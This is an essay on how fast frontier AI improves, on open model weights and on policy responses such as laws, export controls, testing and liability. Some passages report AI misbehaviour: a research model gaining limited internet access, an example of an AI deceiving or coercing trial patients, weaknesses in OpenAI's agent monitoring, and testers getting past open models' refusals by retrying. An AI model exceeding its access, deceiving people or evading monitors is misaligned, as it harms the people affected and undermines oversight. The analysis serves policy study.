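For other harms, nobody knows which number to watch. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will gradually lose their leverage over governments, and they suggest some measures of this, but no exchange could set a threshold for halting the process for 15 minutes. A harm that slow needs the ordinary correction loop rather than a response within seconds, and that loop needs people who can still make officials listen.

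Even in finance, AI could make a fixed rule less reliable. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, warned that firms using similar AI models might all sell at once. It also said a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. Neither the fund's program in 2010 nor Knight's forgotten code had that aim. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Markets and Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on AI and company law, asks what would happen if an AI system found loopholes faster than people could close them. The exchanges took almost 11 months to correct a midpoint rule that nobody was trying to exploit. The thresholds for trading halts are public, so a capable system could search for ways to profit while staying just short of them.

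## Regulating frontier AI in 2026: the speed of rules and the speed of models

The Chicago exchange could halt trading within seconds because it had written the rule in advance. American law has few such rules for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate it, but none had become law. Whether laws like these could take effect in time depends partly on how fast the models improve.

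### What the 3.6 months measures

The best-known measure comes from METR, the outside evaluator that assessed Anthropic. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a task takes a skilled person, and the tasks mostly involve software. In March 2025 the best models could complete one-hour tasks about half the time. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

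METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays programmers and other specialists to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the chance of success on a task of any length. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

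METR's chart doesn't show that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share it as a sign of this. A horizon of 27 hours describes how hard a task is, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are also new to the project, so an employee who knew it well would often finish sooner.

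A 50% chance of success is too low for much real work. Suppose a model's odds of success double each time the task length halves. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 98% of the time on tasks of about half an hour. The real curve may be steeper or flatter, and METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure reliability as high as 99%.

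The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

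Forecasters have found the trend hard to predict even a few months ahead. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. November's 27 hours is close to the original guess, although METR measured it on different tasks.

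Horizons are also much shorter for some kinds of work. METR (2026) reported in a January list of limitations that they are 40–100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. One model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

The November update included some tasks that need judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models are improving at this too. METR rated the newest ones "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

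AI companies' own data suggest a wider gap between tests and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the work their employees give it. An extrapolation of METR's chart puts the September horizon at 26.7 hours for 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the real horizons about 12 and 9 minutes.

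That comparison may be too harsh. Naam's extrapolation relies on scores from a different index, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the employees' requests may have been impossible. If one in five were, even a perfect system could succeed at most 80% of the time. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to dismiss, and it is a reason to be cautious about treating METR's horizons as a description of what AI does at work.

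### Faster research at Anthropic

If AI models speed up research on their successors, the doubling time may shrink. To check whether this was happening, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

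Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but it found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautioned that other work may not have sped up as much.

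Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could list what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but couldn't describe it.

The missing material matters because public evidence gives a different impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic to get the full report.

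Still, Anthropic had less control over METR than Ethyl had over Kehoe. METR took no payment from Anthropic, could disclose that the company had redacted evidence, and published a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's own. It also admitted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

Anthropic's public account lagged behind what it knew. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

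In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the same risks did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expectations for future models rather than on observed progress. The filing came almost four months after 15 July, long enough for the time horizons METR measures to double once.

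### Five doublings before a law starts

All three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

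The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further in some ways. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, much as Marklund and colleagues would limit an optimizer's capability instead of reviewing it more often. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

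At METR's rate, the length of task that models can complete doubles five times in 18 months. If the trend held, it would rise 32-fold while companies and officials waited for the main rules to begin. A horizon of 27 hours would become about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work for one person.

Congress would have to pass the draft first. The last column of the table allows a hypothetical year for that.

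| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's November update) | 32-fold | 320-fold |
| 4 months (METR's earlier chart, as Newsroom America describes it) | 23-fold | 180-fold |
| 6.5 months (METR's long-run trend) | 7-fold | 25-fold |

Small errors in the doubling time greatly change the projected growth. If METR's figure is off by up to 10% in either direction, growth over 18 months could be anywhere from 23-fold to 47-fold.

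The trend also can't continue for as long as the older cases took. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months for the 13 years that the ozone treaty took, a model that started with 27-hour tasks would eventually complete tasks that take a person more than 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. Eighteen months is a much shorter extrapolation, but a shortage of chips or ideas could still slow growth in that time, and AI-assisted research could speed it up.

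### Why longer tasks don't mean proportionate harm

A 32-fold rise in task length would not mean 32 times as much capability, let alone 32 times as much harm. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount, the way degrees Celsius do for temperature. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found in METR's data that a model can get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

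Harm also depends on what people use a model for, how many people it affects and how well they can defend themselves. The forgotten code that nearly ruined Knight Capital could not have completed any of METR's tasks. A flawed résumé filter makes decisions that would take a person a minute or two. METR would treat a million such decisions as one short task repeated, so the filter could ruin many careers without raising any model's measured time horizon.

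Some harms may require a long series of difficult steps, and such harms could become feasible quite suddenly. Suppose a particular fraud takes a skilled person 400 hours, and a model's odds of success vary with task length as in the earlier example. A model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed about 6% of the time. After four doublings, which take a little over 14 months, it would succeed about 52% of the time. Further doublings would add less and less, because success can't exceed 100%. The amount of harm would still depend on whether anyone tried the fraud and whether banks caught it.

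Task length matters for supervision because people often check an AI agent's work when it has finished. An agent that takes on longer tasks therefore does more work between checks. In terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's timing rule, it may travel further before each review, even if reviewers are just as diligent.

### Corrections that took days

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could regulate AI much faster than by passing a law. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. METR's horizons would have grown by about an eighth in that time.

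The government also got OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework that would let officials see top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

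The withdrawal is good evidence against the claim that governments can't keep up with AI at all, but weaker evidence that they will stop the right models. The government keeps its framework for reviewing models secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the order prevented any harm. The government acted quickly partly because officials already had the legal power they used, had to deal with only one company, which obeyed, and could skip the public argument that a statute requires.

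Companies can stop their own systems even faster. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had announced a two-week pause of some training in August. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

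The new system might have shortened OpenAI's slow response in the incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe. But the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, whereas the Chicago exchange's computer acted automatically. If staff take two hours to decide whether an alarm is serious, being able to stop the job within half a minute of that decision helps little.

Staff also can't act on activity that their monitors miss. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found weaknesses in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

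OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. At METR's rate, an 11-day pause sets a company back by about a tenth of a doubling in the length of task its models can complete. During a six-month pause, rivals that kept going at that rate would more than triple the length of task their models could complete. A company might well pause voluntarily for a week or two, but it would find it harder to keep pausing if a problem took half a year to fix. A law that also bound its rivals would help most in that case.

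### When AI speeds up the repair

AI can also help people find and repair damage sooner, which would shorten the response lag even as models improve. An emergency in October 2026 gives some support for this. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to examine PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026).

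Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) states that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

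In November, CyberScoop wrote that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents, some of which ran on cheap open models. The attacks were faster and more persistent than before, but the centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

The PHP case therefore shows that AI can help defenders, but not that they will generally win, because websites still have to install a fix after a flaw is found. Suppose researchers used to need 100 days to find a flaw, and websites needed another 30 to install the fix. If AI cuts the search to one day, the total falls from 130 days to 31. Websites account for 30 of those 31 days, and a better model for finding flaws wouldn't shorten them. Meanwhile, attackers can start as soon as they learn of the flaw.

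Software is also unusually easy to repair. PHP's maintainers could write each fix once, and every website could easily copy it. Contaminated soil in Ogoniland and the depleted ozone layer can't be repaired by copying a fix. AI should speed up correction most where the repair consists mainly of information, and less where people must agree on something, build something or wait for natural processes.

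### Whether harm has to wait for adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society has more time than the progress of AI models suggests. They distinguish between inventing better methods, turning them into products and getting people to use the products. Inventing a method may take months, but the other two steps usually take much longer. For example, a hospital that buys an AI system has to test it, retrain staff, change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes.

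Electricity is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. Factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large benefits came decades later, once owners had redesigned whole factories around electric power. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, which suggests much faster adoption, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that people used it for only 0.5–3.5% of their working hours.

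Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Hospitals adopted a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Experiences like this make institutions wary. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI system would have to be proved reliable in minor matters before anyone trusted it with major ones. Most harm would then arrive no faster than institutions chose to use AI, and the correction loop would have time to work.

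*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in the same month, describes a danger that doesn't depend on adoption by institutions such as hospitals. A leading company uses its best models internally to do AI research, so each generation helps to build the next, and the models become extremely powerful while most of the economy is still adapting to earlier ones. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the same team's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, denies that advanced AI must spread slowly or that progress has firm speed limits. It also argues that individuals start using chatbots, even for medical and legal questions, without waiting for their institutions to approve.

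Events in 2026 support parts of both positions. OpenAI's employees have early access to the company's models, expert help and strong reasons to use them. If the reliable horizon is about 12 minutes even in their work, a hospital is very unlikely to hand over months-long projects soon. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. Naam finds that the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google observed.

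On the other hand, AI has sped up research at Anthropic roughly on the scenario's schedule, or ahead of it. Mowshowitz puts METR's estimate several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. The short horizons at OpenAI don't contradict this, because a company can get a lot of value from millions of small tasks that AI does quickly, even if people still plan and check the work. Mowshowitz also sees no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though this is hard to evaluate because Anthropic has redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

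Much of the disagreement is about who has to adopt AI before it can do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that hospitals, courts and power companies will adopt it slowly, because they face lawsuits and regulators if they get it wrong. The argument is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model for research as soon as they have trained it, and for criminals, who don't need anyone's permission. Slowness can even increase the harm when institutions are attacked. A website that takes 30 days to approve a security update is slow to benefit from AI, while attackers can use it immediately.

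An 18-month wait may be reasonable for rules about AI in hospitals, because hospitals will probably take at least that long to change how they work, but it is much too long for the first reports on what AI companies do with unreleased models. Congress could make the reporting rules start earlier, since a duty to report takes less preparation than a new inspectorate.

The two camps already agree on the case for such reports. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both wrote that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improved itself, would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. A year later, METR had seen much of what a government would need to judge how close Anthropic was to such an explosion, but could publish less than half of the evidence it considered most informative.

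## Open model weights: a release that cannot be withdrawn

The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 because customers reached them only through services Anthropic controlled. If the company had already published the models' weights, it could still have closed its own service, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could have kept using the models.

### What a developer gives away

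A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. They determine how it turns a request into an answer, so anyone with the weights, some standard software and enough computing power can run the whole model. Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable hard drive. Amazon lets anyone download the weights, which makes Ergo an open-weight model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and let customers send requests to the models.

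A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban a customer, improve a filter after someone bypasses it, or shut the model down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared open and closed ones in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights, because people can run copies on private computers that nobody monitors.

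Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard stays in the weights after release, but people who hold the weights can often reverse the training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times, without reversing the training. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that another group of testers tried, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

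A developer can publish a safer version later, but the people most likely to misuse the old one have no reason to switch. Nobody can cancel a download the way exchanges cancelled trades after the Flash Crash, and files don't slowly break down as CFCs do in the atmosphere. An old model does become less dangerous for hacking as defenders acquire newer and better models, because a lot depends on whether the attacker or the defender has the better tools. Defenders' newer models help much less if the old one can explain how to make a weapon, since the explanation will work just as well in ten years.

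### How far behind open models are

Open models have trailed the best closed ones by some months, which gives people time to prepare. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a public closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

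Epoch AI has made similar comparisons for several years and lists them in *Open-weight models*. In October, its researcher Barry found a longer lag for hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| Measured by | Ability | Date | Open models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | Average of the leading models | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | Average of the leading models | 4 |
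| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

AISI thought the lag in hacking was shrinking, since it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's later figure doesn't show that the lag has grown again, because the two groups used different tests. The choice of index matters too. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) cites an index on which Kimi was behind only one closed model when it first appeared in October. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so open models are further behind the best existing models than the table shows.

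If open models continue to lag the best public models by three to seven months, an open model will match today's best about a year before the main measures of the SAFE AI Act could take effect, even if Congress passed the draft immediately.

Criminals already use open models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in its November report, attributed the low cost of AI-assisted attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorized access to closed models. The centre didn't estimate how many attacks relied on open models and how many on resellers, so its report can't show how much safer people would be without open models. Still, a closed developer can cut off a reseller it discovers, while Moonshot can't cut off anyone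 who has Kimi's weights.

Attacks using open models can cost very little. AISI measured how far models could get through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A run cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

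### What openness is good for

Some benefits of open weights come from the same permanence that creates the risk. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep patient records on site, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model. A researcher can repeat an experiment years later on the same model. AISI, which warns about open models, uses them in its safety research because some experiments require access to the weights.

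Open weights therefore restore part of the feedback channel that closed companies control. Outsiders can examine an open model's internals without its developer's permission, just as Patterson could collect snow without Ethyl's. Their findings may also apply to closed models if developers build both in similar ways.

Publishing a model's weights also increases competition. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the computers to serve them. Krywko (2026) points out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines, which could help Moonshot compete with American developers.

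Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks open models also help to balance attack and defence. Volunteers who maintain a small piece of software may have no access to a restricted hacking model, but they can use an open one to search their own code for flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects the search for flaws to force the industry into a new and expensive way of working with software.

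Open weights could also keep power from becoming too concentrated. Drago and Laine fear a small group of owners and officials, who would find it harder to exclude people who already have a capable model. The largest open models still need expensive hardware, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best existing models within a year or less. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks openness could spread power too widely, and warned that a world dominated by open models could become "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it would lose business in such a world.

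### What it is worth to be able to stop

Suppose people can use a new model for two periods. Using it yields a benefit of 10 per period, but there is a 20% chance that it also does harm of 60 per period, and they can find out only by using it. On average the first period is worth −2, which is the benefit of 10 minus an expected harm of 12.

If they can stop, they will continue only if the model turns out to be harmless. The second period is then worth 80% of 10, or 8, which brings the total to 6. If they can't stop, the second period is worth −2 like the first, and the total is −4. They should therefore use the model only if they can withdraw it, even though the benefits, possible harm and odds are the same in both cases. Over ten periods, the totals would be 70 and −20.

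The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to build on wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. They found that people who compare only the average benefits and average costs will make irreversible choices too readily, even if they don't mind taking risks, because they overlook what they could learn by waiting. Claude Henry (1974) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

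The effect is clearer if the chance of harm is only 10% and research will reveal by the second period whether the model is harmful, even if nobody uses it. Releasing the model irreversibly at once is then worth 4 per period, or 8 in total, but waiting one period and releasing it only if it is harmless is worth 90% of 10, or 9. If people could stop using the model, starting at once would be worth 4 + 9 = 13, so irreversibility is the only reason to wait here.

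A developer that keeps its model weights private can still publish them later, but publication can't be undone. The choice between building on land and leaving it wild has the same asymmetry. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply similar reasoning to AI policy as a whole, arguing that if transformative AI is possible, the case for governments to keep as many options open as they can is "overwhelmingly strong".

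### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman applied the value of waiting to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, a new technology speeds up growth in the many sectors that adopt it, but it may turn out to cause a disaster. Some of those sectors might then be unable to go back to the old technology. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they can be that none is coming. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later.

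One of their counterintuitive results is that faster growth is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity. The two-period example can show the same effect. If the chance of harm stays at 10% but both the benefits and the harm double in the second period, an irreversible release is worth 4 + 8 = 12, while waiting is worth 18. If the benefits and harm instead halve in the second period, release is worth 6 and waiting only 4.5. When a technology is growing quickly, waiting gives up a small benefit now to avoid a mistake later, when much more is at stake.

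Acemoglu and Lensman also find that applying the same rule to every sector helps but isn't generally enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they tentatively favour a tax on machine learning and limits on its use in particular sectors. Open weights would weaken only part of this approach. A regulator could still forbid hospitals to use an untested model, because hospitals could lose their licences, but the developer could no longer keep the model away from criminals.

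Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that this case for delay depends on how people learn. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Gans argued that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, delay also postpones the discovery, and faster adoption may be better. The case is stronger when people can reverse adoption. With the 20% chance of harm, the example gives these totals:

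| How people learn of the harm | Whether use can stop | Value of starting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by using the model | Yes | 6 | 0 |
| Only by using the model | No | −4 | 0 |
| From research, without using it | Yes | 6 | 8 |
| From research, without using it | No | −4 | 8 |

If only use reveals the harm, waiting is worth nothing, because people who wait know no more in the second period than in the first. Starting then would lose them 2 on average, so they never start.

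Gans is therefore right when research can't find the harm and the developer can withdraw the model. The advice reverses when the developer can't withdraw it, because the harm is discovered too late for the discovery to be of much use. Acemoglu and Lensman are right if time or research reveals the harm, whether or not use can stop. Real models have several possible harms, so they belong in more than one row. For example, testers can measure a model's hacking ability in a laboratory, but not its effect on elections.

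Developers can also get much of the learning that Gans wants without releasing the weights, by first offering the model as a closed service. Millions of people can then use it, and the developer can still shut it down.

### Testing before release

A test on a small group combines the two ways of learning. In the example with the 20% chance of harm, suppose a tenth of the users try the model in the first period. The average loss from this test is only 0.2. If the test is enough to reveal any harm, people can release the model to everyone in the second period when it is safe, for a total of 7.8. That is better than starting at full scale, and it works even if nobody could undo the full release.

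In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles analyse this kind of test and ask who should decide on it. Suppose a country has 99 households and one AI developer. Each licence is worth $50 to its buyer but does $1 of damage to each household and to the developer, $100 in total. The developer charges $50 and suffers only $1 of the damage, so it releases the model.

A tax equal to the actual damage to the households would correct this if the developer knew how much damage to expect. But developers may be more optimistic than everyone else. A developer that expects the damage to be 20 cents per person thinks each licence will cost it about $20, counting both the tax and its own losses, so it still expects to make $30. The tax will actually be $99 per licence, but the model will already be in use when the tax is charged.

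The regulator could instead set the tax in advance, based on its own estimate. That works for the final decision to release, because a high enough tax makes any developer withdraw. It works less well for choosing the size of the test, because an optimistic developer expects good results and so tests on too many people. To correct this exactly, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct control works better in their model. The regulator sets the size of the test, looks at the results, then approves the AI model or orders its withdrawal.

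More than 50 financial regulators have let companies try new products on a limited group of customers, following a British scheme that began in 2015. The US government's framework for reviewing models before release would be a natural place for such tests if it covered open models.

The model assumes that developers can reverse a release and that a withdrawn algorithm does no further harm. Neither assumption holds for open weights, so a regulator would have to finish testing before the developer publishes them. That needn't be difficult to arrange. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and published its weights 12 days later, on 4 November. A regulator with the necessary powers could have required a longer gap and made publication depend on the test results.

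A small test may also miss the harm. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the chance of learning anything rises with the number of users. For instance, if 10,000 users are certain to reveal a harm, 2,500 might have a 50% chance of revealing it and 100 only a 10% chance. Some harms might appear only when everybody uses the AI model, in which case only a release would reveal them.

Misuse is even harder to test for, because volunteers on a hosted service don't behave like criminals who have the weights. Hired attackers would need the weights too, so they could remove the safeguards first. Even then, they could only find what the model can do with today's tools, and criminals can keep improving the software around an open model for years after its tests end. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

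These mistakes do serious harm if nobody can undo the release. Suppose the small test in the example misses a harmful model half the time, and a harmful model it misses looks exactly like a safe one. One in nine of the models that pass will be harmful, and the total falls from 7.8 to 2.8. Testing is still better than doing nothing, but it loses most of its value.

### When the harm exceeds what the developer owns

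Liability could make developers test carefully without any regulator, as long as they could pay for the damage. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses what happens when they can't. Suppose a company with assets of $1 billion plans a release that has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm. A $50 million precaution would remove the danger, and it is well worth taking because the expected harm is $100 million. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so without the precaution it expects to pay only $10 million (1% of $1 billion), and it saves money by skipping it.

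The shortfall grows with the harm. If the release might do $1 trillion of damage instead, the company still expects to pay $10 million. It also has little reason to buy insurance against losses that would fall on other people. A law could require insurance, but insurers have limited assets too.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume a similar limit, under which a developer never pays more in tax than it earns from sales in the same period. Charging for actual damage then fails even if the developer and the public agree about the risks, while their system of tests and approval still works. A company that gives its weights away may earn very little from them, so a limit based on sales would protect it more than it would protect a company that charges for every request.

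In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes collecting some of the missing money before a catastrophe. Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller harms that could easily have been much worse. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough willing patients, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. The company can compensate these patients, but the incident also shows that it deployed a system that will deceive people to reach its goal. A more capable system might have done harm that nobody could pay for.

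Suppose a company with $50 billion deploys a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a related but smaller accident that costs $20 million. In the catastrophe, $950 billion would go unpaid, which is an expected shortfall of $95 million. Because the smaller accident is 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, a court could make up this shortfall by awarding $9.5 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens. The company could pay this, and it would have a reason to prevent the catastrophe as well as the accident.

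American law would have to change first. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. The award in the example is 475 times the compensation. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If it thought the catastrophe was ten times less likely, the award would fall to $950 million. Experts on AI risk disagree about the chance by more than a factor of ten.

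An attacker may strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and run it on a private machine, so the victims may never learn which model it was. If they do, the developer can argue that the attacker caused the harm. A developer in China may also have few assets that an American court can reach. A large award might make the developer hesitate before its next release, but it would not remove the copies already in circulation. Weil's proposal therefore depends on developers fearing damages before they publish, so it will work best on rich companies that expect to be sued where they do business.

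### Harms that heal and delays that don't

Most of the harm AI has done so far doesn't look permanent. Companies have restored their systems after attacks, banks can reverse some fraudulent payments, and programmers repair flaws once they know about them. Even if a release can't be withdrawn, the harm it causes needn't be permanent if people can adapt to it.

In the two-period example, suppose that people can't stop using a harmful model, but after one bad period they learn to defend themselves and the harm falls from 60 to 10. The benefit of continued use then equals the harm, and the total is 6, the same as if they could stop.

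Lambert made a similar argument about Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. That autumn, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the model's weights had been released by accident. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had by then reached about the same level, and more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public evidence that much had changed.

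Several serious software flaws then became public in October, including those in PHP. Lambert mostly stood by the claim but admitted being nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. The attack on Firefox supports part of Lambert's case, because a criminal would still have to get people to visit a website containing it. The National Cyber Security Centre's finding that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness also supports part of the case. The centre said that current hacking agents are easy to detect, though future ones might be stealthier.

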